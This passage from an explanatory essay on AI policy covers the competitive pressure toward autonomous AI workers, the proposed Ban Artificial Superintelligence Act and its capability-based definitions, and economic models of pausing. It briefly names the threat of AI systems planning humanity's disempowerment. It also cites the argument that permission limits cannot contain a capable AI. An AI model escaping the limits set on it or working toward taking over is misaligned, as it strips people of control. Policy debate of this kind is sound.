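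A government can remove this pressure within its borders by requiring every firm to keep the reviewer, but competition between countries is harder to control. A country that chose Agent World would double its output relative to a Tool World rival in about 19 years at Sytsma's mean growth rates, or about 28 years at the median rates. Sytsma did not model trade, the spread of technology or war, so the real gap could be much smaller or larger. A country that restricted AI workers could still import cheap goods and new medicines from one that didn't, but it might fall behind militarily.

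*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused, and that Amodei favours trying to slow down on similar terms. Such statements are easy to make, but they suggest that both leaders attribute part of the rush to competition. Tegmark adds that a country gains nothing by winning a race to build an AI it can't control, so each government has a selfish reason to restrain its own companies. That argument will persuade only governments that believe the danger is real.

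### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a far stricter limit. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the announcement cited the Hugging Face attack. The bill has not become law.

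Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. A new cabinet-level agency would watch for dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements to stop other countries from building such systems.

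The magazine *Reason* objected in November 2026 that the ban would criminalize today's AI. The worry is reasonable because the first definition requires only that a system match people across a broad range of tasks. Models that write long mathematical proofs, translate large programs and outscore doctors on written cases may already meet it. That same month, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

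Both definitions depend on what a system can do, not on what its operators permit it to do. The bill would therefore outlaw a highly capable adviser that only answers questions, along with the AI workers of Agent World. A less capable program that controls a power grid could remain legal. Regulating by capability makes sense if, as Yudkowsky argues, restricting permissions can't contain a sufficiently capable AI. If restrictions can contain it, the ban would also forbid many systems with limited authority that might deliver growth more safely.

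The economic models are more consistent with a pause than with a permanent ban. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every industry should eventually adopt the technology if no disaster occurs. But their model measures damage only as lost output and assumes that people survive a disaster. In Jones's model, which allows for extinction, a 2% yearly risk of it is enough to justify stopping at once, even if continuing would bring 10% annual growth.
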